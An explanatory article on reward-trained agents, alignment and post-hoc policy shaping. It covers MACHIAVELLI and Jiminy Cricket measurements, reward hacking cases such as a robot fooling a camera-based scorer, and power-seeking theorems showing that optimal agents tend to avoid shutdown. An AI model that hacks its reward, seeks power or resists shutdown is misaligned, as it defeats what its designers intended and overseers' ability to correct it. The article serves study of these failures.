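# Reward and alignment in agents trained only for reward, and whether the balance can be adjusted after training

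## The basic terms of reinforcement learning and alignment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Researchers use it for games, robotics and the defence of computer networks, where they can often measure success more easily than they can specify the steps that lead to it. The program tries actions, receives rewards, and comes to favour the actions that led to high rewards. This procedure has no built-in rule about honesty or harm, so the program can learn to lie if lying earns points without losing any.

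Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. A trained program that behaves badly can be retrained with a corrected reward, but this can be slow and expensive. A group at Kitware, a software company in New York State, has instead tried leaving the program unchanged and adjusting its choices from outside, with one number that sets the strength of the adjustment. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to programs that play text games, and *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) applies it to programs that defend a simulated network against an attacker. Judging whether the method works requires a few terms, some of which people use loosely.

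### Agents, rewards and policies

In the introduction to their textbook, Sutton and Barto describe reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to maximise a reward. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a number, called the reward, and a new state.

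In a text game, the situation is a passage of the story, the actions are the available choices, and the reward comes from the game's points. In the network simulation, the situation is a partial report on which machines show signs of intrusion, and the actions include removing malware, setting up decoys and restoring a machine to its original state. The reward consists only of penalties, so the best possible score is zero.

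The agent is trained to maximise the total of these numbers over time. For a game that ends after T steps, the simplest total is R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. A later chapter of the textbook, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adds a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^(k−1). The network study sets γ at 0.99, so a penalty a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same penalty on the next step. Because later rewards count towards the total, the agent can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. It can also learn to take a harmful step that earns no reward itself but makes a later reward possible.

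A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s. Sutton and Barto point out in *Introduction* that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. So anyone who can change the action probabilities can change what the agent does without changing anything it has learned.

The last basic term is the action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a). It is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s now and follows its policy from then on. An action's value often differs from its immediate reward. For example, opening a door may earn no points but still have a high action value because it leads to points later. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to estimate action values from experience, and the estimates can be wrong.

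### A guard at a gate

Suppose a guard blocks a gate in a text game, and the agent can kill him, deceive him, or take a longer path around. After training, the action values are 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Killing the guard can have a value of 3 even if the game awards no points for it, because the agent can collect points beyond the gate if it gets through quickly and nobody raises the alarm.

An agent that always took the action with the highest value would kill the guard every time. Many agents choose less rigidly, through a formula called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

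π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b))

The agent raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each action value, then divides each result by the sum of the results. At the gate, the sum is about 30.19.

| Action | Action value | exp(value) | Probability | Moral rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 3 | 20.09 | 0.67 | killing, physical harm |
| Deceive the guard | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 | deception |
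| Walk round | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 | none |

This agent breaks a moral rule about nine times in ten when it meets the guard, though nobody designed it to be cruel. It also gives up a little reward, because the average value of its choice is about 2.58, compared with 3 for the agent that always kills.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the values. The course slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) give the example of adding 1,000 to every value, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Values of 1,003, 1,002 and 1,001 would give the same probabilities as 3, 2 and 1, which are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

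Multiplying the values does change the probabilities. If the game counted its points in tens, so that the values were 30, 20 and 10, the agent would kill the guard more than 99.99 per cent of the time. To control this, softmax often includes a temperature τ, a positive number that divides every action value before the exponential is taken. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that at a temperature of 1, an action worth two less than another is chosen about 14 per cent as often, which is the ratio between walking round and killing in the table. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At 10, they are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, which is close to choosing at random. The text-game study applies softmax to the raw action values with no separate temperature, so the size of a game's values affects how often the agent chooses its highest-valued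 action.

The agents in the network study do not need this conversion, because their training method, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts a neural network that outputs action probabilities directly.

### What it means to train only for reward

When an agent is trained only for reward, nothing else changes its policy. *Introduction* describes the reward signal as "the primary basis for altering the policy". If low reward follows an action, the policy may change to select another action in that situation. The text games come from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, whose makers attached labels such as "deception" and "killing" to the choices in each scene. The base agent in the study by Mujtaba and colleagues learns from game points alone, so it would learn the same policy even if all the labels were wrong or missing.

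The text-game agent starts with some knowledge of English, because it represents its possible actions using DeBERTa, a language model that other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. That knowledge may well affect which patterns the agent picks up easily, but what it learns to do with the text it reads still depends on points.

A modern chatbot is trained differently from a game agent. Its developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then train it on people's judgements about which answers are better, and in many cases then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as passing a software test. The second stage often uses reinforcement learning too, with a reward that comes from a model of human preferences. The two kinds of system therefore differ in what the reward represents and in what they learned before training on it. By the time a chatbot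 trains on a task reward, its policy already reflects a great deal of human writing and approval, and it may decline to kill the guard for reasons it did not learn from a game score. The game agent has no comparable training in what people approve of. Findings about one kind of system are thus weak evidence about the other. Bad conduct by a game agent does not show that a chatbot will behave badly, and a control that works on a game agent may do little for a chatbot.

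### Intention, reward and measure

In the network study, Mujtaba and colleagues describe alignment broadly, as how an agent's actions correspond to human values, intentions and priorities. Nobody can score that directly, so alignment has to be defined more narrowly when evaluating experiments, as behavior that respects stated values or constraints according to a named measure. This definition separates three things that discussions of "misaligned" agents tend to conflate: what the designer wanted, what the agent is rewarded for, and what the researcher measures.

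Sutton and Barto use chess to illustrate the gap between intention and reward. The designer wants the agent to win, but if the agent is also rewarded for taking the opponent's pieces, it may find a way to take them even if it loses the game. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they advise rewarding only what one really wants accomplished. This is easy in chess, where winning has a precise definition, and much harder where the aim is "get through the gate, but behave decently".

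A reward can also leave out the thing a researcher measures, as it does in the network study. The agent loses 0.1 for each ordinary machine that the attacker holds beyond the first, 1 for each server, 1 whenever it restores a machine, and 10 when the attacker manages to disrupt a service. But Mujtaba and colleagues deliberately excluded the servers that matter most to the operator (in the smallest network, one database server, one front-end server and one authentication server), so that doing well on reward would not automatically mean doing well on alignment. An attacker could hold the database server for a whole game without reducing the agent's reward. This makes for a clean test, but it also means that the experimenters partly created the conflict between reward and alignment in this study.

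The measure of ethical violations in the text-game study also differs from what people care about. A violation is an action that breaks one of a list of moral rules, and the measure counts the scenes in which the agent commits one. Mujtaba and colleagues use ten kinds of violation, including deception, stealing, killing and spying, and scale the result so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. A score of 100 is therefore far from blameless, and a score of 150 means 50% more violations than the random agent commits.

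The count is crude. Its definition of deception includes white lies. Under the formula for total violations, a scene counts once whether the player killed someone or told a white lie, so an agent that switched from killing the guard to deceiving him would show no improvement in the total, although its separate score for killing would fall. A longer playthrough also gives an agent more scenes in which to commit violations.

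The network measure gives credit at each step where the defender prevents or repairs an attack on a critical server, so a server that nobody attacked earns no credit, just like one that the attacker took and kept. The researchers call this measure a proxy for broader objectives, and the violation count is also a proxy. A proxy can still be useful. If an agent's violations drop by half, its conduct has very likely improved in some way, but the count includes only labelled actions, and an agent could do harm that no label covers.

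### During training and after it

Developers can try to protect the guard either during training or after it. A training-time method changes what the agent learns, for instance by adding a penalty for harm to the reward or by lowering the action values of harmful actions during learning. The balance between reward and good conduct then becomes part of the finished policy, and changing it normally requires retraining. In the text-game study, each agent took several hours to train and could play only one game, so ten games at five different balances would require fifty agents.

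A post-hoc control changes a finished agent's choices without changing its learned policy. Researchers in both Kitware studies, who say "test-time" where others say "post-hoc", use a method called policy shaping. It mixes the agent's action probabilities with an outside signal about which actions are harmful or helpful. The shaping weight α sets the mixture and ranges from 0, where only the trained policy counts, to 1, where only the outside signal does. Building the outside signal can still require training, and in the text-game study it meant training a separate classifier for each kind of harm. But those classifiers were trained on other games and then used for all ten test games, and moving α from 0.2 to 0.6 requires no training.

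The question is whether a person can change one number after training and greatly reduce violations while losing little reward. Both conditions matter because any control can make the agent stand still in front of the gate, where it harms nobody but earns nothing. The interesting settings produce policies near the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy offers more reward without more harm, or less harm without less reward.

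At the gate, walking round is worth 1 and killing is worth 3, whatever α is, so an agent that walks round gives up 2 of a possible 3. The total loss over a whole game can stay small only if such conflicts are rare or the harmless action is usually worth nearly as much as the harmful one.

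## Why maximising reward can produce harmful behaviour

In the gate example, killing the guard had the highest action value by assumption. There are four main arguments for expecting something similar from rewards that people actually use. A reward can leave out something that people value. It can directly reinforce harmful behaviour. It can make power useful as a means to almost anything else. And an agent can sometimes raise its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

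### A reward that leaves something out

Imagine a person who cares about several features of the world, and an agent whose reward depends on only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this case mathematically. In their model all the features draw on limited resources, such as time, money or attention, so an agent that has reached the limit can raise one feature only by lowering another. The argument comes to this:

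Premise 1: The reward leaves out at least one thing that people value.

Premise 2: The agent can give up some of that thing in exchange for more reward.

Premise 3: Training pushes the agent towards the highest reward it can reach.

Conclusion: The agent gives up the omitted thing, down to the least that the world allows.

A small example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose people value two goods, in amounts x and y, with a fixed total supply of x + y = 1. The true value of any division is √x + √y, so each extra bit of a good is worth less than the bit before it. The agent's reward is x alone.

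| x (rewarded) | y (ignored) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The agent maximises its reward by setting x to 1 and y to 0. The true value is then 1, about 29 per cent below the 1.41 that people get from an even split. An agent that starts at x = 0 raises the true value for the first half of the way, and a designer who watched only that half would probably think the reward was good. The trade-off is worst at the end, where the last hundredth of x adds 0.01 to the reward and lowers the true value by almost 0.1.

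Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the same thing happens with any number of goods. If the reward rises continuously with each good it includes, and the agent settles into a final state, every omitted good ends at its minimum. Their proof is that if an omitted good were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded good. This would increase the agent's reward, so the state would not be final.

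Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this result alone does not make the outcome terrible. In the example, the loss cannot exceed 0.41 because y cannot fall below zero. They need two further conditions for the loss to be unlimited. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall very low. They illustrate this with a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. True value rises at first, levels off and then drops. Whichever two of the four goods the designers reward, people end up worse off than at the start.

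The argument depends mostly on Premise 2. A chess program's reward omits nearly everything that people value, but this does no harm because the program cannot win a game by sacrificing someone's health. One way to protect an omitted good is therefore to prevent the agent from changing it. Suppose x starts at 0.2 and y at 0.5, with 0.3 of the supply unused. An agent that must hold y constant will raise x to 0.5, and the true value will reach its maximum of 1.41. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under such a restriction, every increase in reward also increases true value. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prevent an agent from changing the many things that nobody has specified.

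Their other remedy is to change the reward along the way. At x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, a little more x is worth twice as much to people as a little more y, so rewarding x makes sense at first. Once the agent passes the even split, someone has to switch the reward to y or stop the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can guarantee improvement, but only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and does not interfere with the person making the changes. If the agent might waste resources, the safest plan in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a control that people can keep adjusting, but it applies to changing what the agent pursues, which a shaping weight does not do.

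*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designers usually cannot simply write better rewards. It compares rewards to contracts between people, which economists have long known to be incomplete because writing everything down is costly and nobody foresees every situation. On this view, misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem that better engineering will not eliminate.

A newer objection is that capable AI systems already understand what a reward leaves out. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the reasons a decent person would give. This is good evidence that the model could recognise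 a value nobody had mentioned, but weaker evidence about training for reward, since nobody was rewarding the model for faster cures. An agent that knows people care about y still earns more reward by ignoring it, and training on x alone would keep strengthening that choice. The objection is weaker still for a text-game agent, which nobody has trained on human approval.

### A reward that pays for harm

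Sometimes the reward counts the harmful act itself as a success. If the best harmful course of action earns more in total than any harmless one, and training finds the course that earns most, the trained agent does harm. The comparison has to be between whole courses of action, because a game might award ten points for a theft and still discourage stealing if the theft closes off a part of the story worth twenty.

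Making the harmless option easier helps when the reward ignores harm and the agent harms people to save time, but it does little when the harm itself earns points. The two cases can look identical from outside. Suppose someone improves the path around the gate, so that it takes no longer than killing the guard and raises no alarm. If the game gives no points for the killing itself, walking round is now worth 3 points, the same as killing him, and the agent gains nothing by violence. But if the game gives 2 points for the killing and 1 for whatever lies beyond the gate, killing is worth 3 and walking round is worth 1, however good the path is.

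Changing the reward may not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a result by Leike and colleagues that, for any desired behaviour, there is in principle a reward function that makes it optimal. It also cites work by Abel and colleagues showing that a reward that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express every possible ranking of policies. A designer may therefore be able to make the desired behaviour optimal but still be unable to rank other policies correctly. That ranking matters because trained agents seldom reach the very best policy.

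A more practical difficulty is that the person worried about harm often didn't set the reward. A game's author may award points for murder because murder makes a good story. A website's owner may rank articles by clicks because clicks bring in money, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite clickbait and misinformation as consequences. Someone who takes over such a score may see exactly what is wrong with it but lack the authority to change it or a better measure to replace it.

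Employers face the same difficulty with commission. A salesman paid for each sale would often earn more by lying, yet plenty of salesmen do not lie, because they also consider that other people regard it as wrong. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* concludes that machines will need technical tools for doing the same, so that an agent weighs the wrongness of an action as well as its reward. A harm classifier is a rough tool of this kind, since its verdict can count against an action that the game still rewards.

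### Power as a means to reward

An agent may also do harm in order to keep its options open. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different goals call for the same means, such as money or survival. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

A fork in a road illustrates the core of the argument. If the agent goes left, it reaches a single end state and stays there forever. If it goes right, it can choose one of three end states and stay there forever. Only the long-run average reward counts, so rewards along the way don't matter. If we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

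The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, of which six put the 4 on the left and eighteen put it on the right. Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by this kind of shuffling. They start from any reward function and consider every version made by moving its rewards among the states. An action is optimal for most reward functions, in their sense, if at least as many of these versions favour it as favour the alternative. The proof relies on the fact that whenever left is best, swapping the reward of the left end state with that of one on the right makes right best, so each arrangement that favours left has its own partner that favours right.

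The theorem holds under the following conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent follows an optimal policy for long-run average reward, so that a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.
- The long-run outcomes on the larger side include a copy of those on the smaller side. That is, one can exchange states in pairs so that the smaller set matches part of the larger one.
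- The outcomes on the two sides share no states with any other outcome that could be optimal in the long run.

Shutdown fits this pattern because it is a single state from which the agent can reach no others. Optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown if the agent could settle in at least two other states. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where one wrong turn ends the game and the other turns leave thousands of outcomes open. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including many unlike the game's own score.

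They also define power as a quantity. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can expect when it starts from state s, and let R(s) be the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot influence. Then

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over many possible reward functions and γ is the discount rate. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, an inescapable end state has power 1/2, a state with a free choice between two such ends has 2/3, and a state with three has 3/4. These are the average values of the highest of one, two and three random draws.

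Getting from here to harm takes several steps, and the theorem covers only some of them:

Premise 1: Training produces a policy that is close to optimal for some long-run reward.

Premise 2: The agent faces an irreversible choice in which one side keeps more outcomes open.

Premise 3: The designers' reward is not one of those that favour the side with fewer outcomes.

Premise 4: Keeping those outcomes open hurts somebody, for example because the agent prevents people from switching it off.

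Conclusion: The agent harms people for the sake of options that it can use to earn reward.

In a toy environment, earlier work showed that at least half of shuffled reward functions favour avoiding the dead end, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises that minimum to three quarters. The tendency is stronger in environments with more symmetry, and in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die at once.

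But counting reward functions is a strange way to predict what a particular agent will do, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may still be difficult to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. They also acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the situation from the agent, and that there is no formal account yet of when an agent that seeks power takes it from others, so premise 4 remains unproven.

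An optimal agent does not always seek power. In one of the paper's own examples, going north leads to a choice of three end states, and going north-east leads to a choice of two of the same three. North offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because going north is worthwhile only when the one extra end state is the best.

Thorstad raises a different objection to the argument. Even if power helps with many goals, he argues, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, least of all to the point of disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is a strong reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about an agent trained only for reward, because a reward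 that consists of game points gives the agent no reason to develop any other values.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between the two. It defends the idea that power is useful for very many goals, but finds that this often predicts little, because in many situations none of the agent's options clearly gives more power than the others. Predictions become more reliable when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A character in a text game, or a program that defends a few simulated machines, has no such chance. For these agents, the argument supports the more modest prediction that they will probably learn to avoid being eliminated and to keep useful options open, and that they will harm anyone in their way if the reward does not account for the harm.

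Alexander Turner, who was first author on the theorem's paper, has since questioned Premise 1. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this does not make the agent want reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's habits of finding rubbish and carrying it to the bin grow stronger. It has never been rewarded for pressing the button itself, so training has given it no habit of doing so. Some theorems guarantee that a learning agent ends up with an optimal policy, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in the real world, where a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

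Turner's argument seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that every trained agent is scheming to get reward, but it gives less reason to rule out harm. If killing the guard leads to points, training strengthens that behaviour, whether the agent "wants" the points, the open gate or nothing at all. A robot that has learned to value tidy rooms could also find it useful to stay switched on. In a 2025 note, Turner concedes he had overlooked that language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now treats the matter as a question for experiments.

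His essay deals mainly with methods like the one that trained the network-defence agents. The text-game agent is a little closer to what he criticises, because it chooses actions by their estimated value. But those values only estimate how many points choices in a story will earn, and the agent has no plan to tamper with the system that awards the points.

### Exploiting the scorer

In one racing game, a boat learned to spin in circles collecting bonus items instead of racing. A robot trained to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so the scoring program wrongly counted a grasp. Skalse and colleagues cite both cases and call this kind of failure reward hacking. If some behaviour scores higher than doing the task properly while achieving less, and training can reach that behaviour, then further training can raise the score while making the agent worse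 at its job.

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is the reward the agent actually receives. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that policy π can expect, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

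This means an agent could move from π′ to π and gain proxy reward while lowering the true value. Whether this can happen depends on the environment and on which policies the agent can follow. The definition also covers omission, since moving from the even split to x = 1 raises the reward and lowers the true value. The cases still differ, because an agent that neglects y does produce x, whereas the robot in front of the camera has not grasped anything.

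Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy reward is 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, no choice of rooms leads to hacking. If the proxy rewards only the attic, hacking is possible, because the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Ignoring small differences in value can also be harmless or harmful. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for every room. This causes no hacking if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

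These safe cases disappear once the robot can choose at random. For example, with the proxy that ignores only the kitchen, a policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5 has a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher true reward, 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may follow any policy that gives every action some probability, a proxy is safe from hacking only if either the proxy or the true reward is the same for all policies, or both rank all policies in the same order. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function supplies the weights. Outside these cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other, and an agent with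 enough freedom can make that change. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not prevent hacking, because there is still room for small changes in every direction. The softmax agents of the text games give every action some probability, so they are free to make such changes.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, such as all policies that never choose at random, there is a proxy that cannot be hacked and is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this claim, which holds only if the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line.

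The same paper extends the problem to agents that have a good reward but an inaccurate model of the world. It calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another according to the model but worse in reality. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and small sets don't guarantee safety in general. This matters for any agent that learns in a simulation, because a policy can do very well there and badly on a real network. The paper's one positive result is that, within a limited planning horizon, an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem that tolerates small errors.

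Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. Under it, two policies can make a proxy hackable even if training would never find either of them. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle do more good by solving climate change, but that is not a flaw in the dishwashing reward. Hacking does occur in trained agents, however. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which it appeared in five of nine settings.

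Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition closer to ordinary usage. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For the cleaning robot, a new policy that cleans only the attic counts as hacking if the base policy cleaned two rooms a day on average, but not if it cleaned one, because the new policy is then no worse.

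Laidlaw's less strict definition makes positive results possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a theorem that a proxy repaired with feedback cannot be hacked in this sense. The guarantee is useful, but it means only that the agent will do no worse than the base policy by the true reward. If the base policy sometimes lies to people, an agent that lies just as often can satisfy it.

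### When the arguments apply

All four arguments assume that harm helps the agent get reward and that the agent learns this during training. Harm doesn't help when some harmless policy earns at least as much reward as any harmful one, but the agent may still cause harm in that case. If all three actions at the gate were worth 3, softmax would choose each a third of the time, so the agent would still kill or deceive the guard two times out of three. To remove harmful actions from such an agent's behaviour, the reward for them has to be lower.

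Whether training discovers a harmful action that earns reward depends on how hard the action is to find. A weak agent may never stumble on an elaborate fraud that takes a long chain of steps, but it can discover "Kill the guard" on a menu of three options by trying it once. Good behaviour so far is also limited evidence that it will continue, because better training can suddenly uncover a new strategy. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

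None of the four arguments gives a reason to expect harm if harmful actions reduce reward overall, or if the agent never learns that they increase it. The second condition can change while training continues. It is more stable once the agent stops learning because, as *Two notions of a goal* points out, the agent then only chooses actions and no longer adjusts itself to feedback. It will not learn through reward any harmful actions that training missed, but a harmful habit it has already learned will stay in its action probabilities until somebody changes them.

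## Harmful behaviour measured in agents trained for reward

Whether harmful behaviour earns reward depends partly on the environment, so researchers can check for this before they train an agent. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) checked 25 text adventures from the 1980s games company Infocom. The player types commands and scores points for solving puzzles and moving the story forward. In one scene, the player earns points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In others, the player earns no points for helping an old man and isn't penalised for trying to injure a butler by blowing pepper in his face.

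### Games that reward immoral actions

To find such cases systematically, Hendrycks and colleagues searched the games' source code. A group of students learned the programming language Infocom used, then spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines and marking every place where a player could do something morally significant. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or something else in the game world, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft is a 2, and attempted theft is a 1. An action counts as bad if it is bad in any way, even if something else might outweigh it, so stealing bread for a starving child would still count as theft.

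The researchers also wrote an expert walkthrough for each game, a list of commands that reaches the full score quickly and with few unnecessary immoral actions. In these walkthroughs, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

This figure describes the games, since it was produced without any trained agent. It is good evidence that these games sometimes reward harm rather than merely ignoring it. But it does not mean that 17.2 per cent of immoral actions earn a reward, because the count leaves out immoral actions that earn nothing.

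Hendrycks and colleagues then trained agents on the games. In their main agent, called CALM, a language model proposes possible commands and a second network learns the action value of each. They trained it from five starting points in every game and allowed it 100 actions per playthrough. For comparison, a random agent chose among commands from the same language model using an untrained network. The immorality score adds up the seriousness of every bad action a player takes towards others.

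| Player | Game completed (%) | Immorality | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| Trained for reward | 3.68 | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100 | 14.12 | 0.14 |

The trained agent was about four times as successful as the untrained agent and about 14 per cent more immoral. Both agents chose from the same kind of menu, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of how training affected immorality, and the effect was small. The trained agent's immorality score also ranged from 0.23 in one game to 10.76 in another, so an average difference of 0.38 is weak evidence that training made the agent more immoral.

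The effect was probably small partly because the agent made so little progress. An agent that completes less than 4 per cent of a game never reaches most of the crimes that the game would reward. The harm it did was mostly unnecessary, since a version that the researchers steered away from labelled actions during training completed 3.52 per cent with an immorality score of only 0.13. In this experiment, the reward mostly failed to discourage harm that the agent would have done anyway.

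### Scores on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark

In the MACHIAVELLI games, the player picks from a short menu, so an agent does not have to work out which commands are valid. The benchmark contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. Mujtaba and colleagues describe three measures for scoring a playthrough.

- **Ethical violations** are the scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule. The benchmark lists thirteen kinds, and the ten in the Kitware study leave out broken promises, vandalism and a category for everything else. The kinds overlap, because every killing also counts as physical harm.
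- **Disutility** is the number of scenes in which the player's action makes other characters worse off. A scene counts once, however much they suffer.
- **Power** is a sum over scenes of four kinds of influence: physical, economic, social, and influence over people's well-being. The score for a policy is the average of this sum over several playthroughs.

In the theorem by Turner and colleagues, power means what an agent could achieve, whereas the benchmark measures the influence a character actually exerts. A king who never gives an order would therefore have plenty of power in the theorem's sense but very little by the benchmark's measure.

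Mujtaba and colleagues trained each agent for 50,000 steps and recorded ten playthroughs of its game. They chose ten games from the benchmark's thirty test games, after dropping the two longest and any game that lacked one of the ten kinds of violation. They report that the chosen games have much the same mix of violations as the whole benchmark. The selection still favours games with many kinds of violation, so the scores may not hold for the benchmark's other 124 games.

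The random player's harm score of 100 is its average over 1,000 playthroughs. Points are a percentage of all the points a game offers.

| Player | Points (%) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.67 | 162 |
| Language model told to seek points | 12.84 | 104 |
| Guided by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 |

The agent trained for reward earned about two and a half times as many points as the random player and committed 62 per cent more violations. On a scale where the random player scores 100, the agent scored 164 for power and 177 for disutility. It scored above 100 on all ten kinds of violation, from 130 for spying to 197 for trespassing.

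The language model in the third row is LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It received a description of the scene and an instruction to pick whatever would earn the most points and achievements. Its results for both points and harm were about the same as random choice, but a more capable model given the same instruction might well earn more points and cause more harm.

The 82 in the last row is an average over several players that can read the labels. Each player avoids one kind of violation and ignores points. A player that avoids only deception may still kill people, and those scenes count in full toward its total. The players did much better on the violations they were avoiding, scoring 34 for deception, 30 for killing and 16 for non-physical harm such as bullying. They could not reach zero because in some scenes every option breaks a rule. The least harm possible in the games may therefore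 be well below 82.

The scores also varied widely between games. For killing, the reward-trained agent's average was 162 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 190, and for trespassing it was 197 with a standard deviation of 325. If the agent had scored at least 100 for trespassing in all ten games, an average of 197 would allow a standard deviation of about 308 at most. So in at least one game, the agent trespassed less than the random player did. The same calculation gives the same result for deception, stealing and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the variation to differences in how much the games reward unethical behaviour. This fits the argument that an agent learns harmful behaviour only where it earns points. The variation also makes the average killing score of 162 a poor predictor of the score in any particular game.

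### How longer play raises the count

An agent that survives longer can commit more violations even if it breaks rules less often. Suppose the random player dies after 20 scenes and breaks a rule in 5 of them, while the trained agent survives for 50 scenes and breaks a rule in 8. The trained agent's score is then 160, although it breaks a rule in 16 per cent of its scenes, against 25 per cent for the random player. Dividing by the random player's total corrects for differences in length between games, but not for a good player seeing more of the same game.

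Success can have a similar effect even when the number of scenes stays the same. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some scenes require a violation before the player can progress or unlock an achievement. A player who doesn't reach those scenes won't face that choice.

In the Jiminy Cricket benchmark, the expert walkthroughs have about five times the random agent's immorality score, although their writers tried to avoid needless harm. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also divide immorality by the share of the game completed, and by this measure the expert walkthroughs do best by far.

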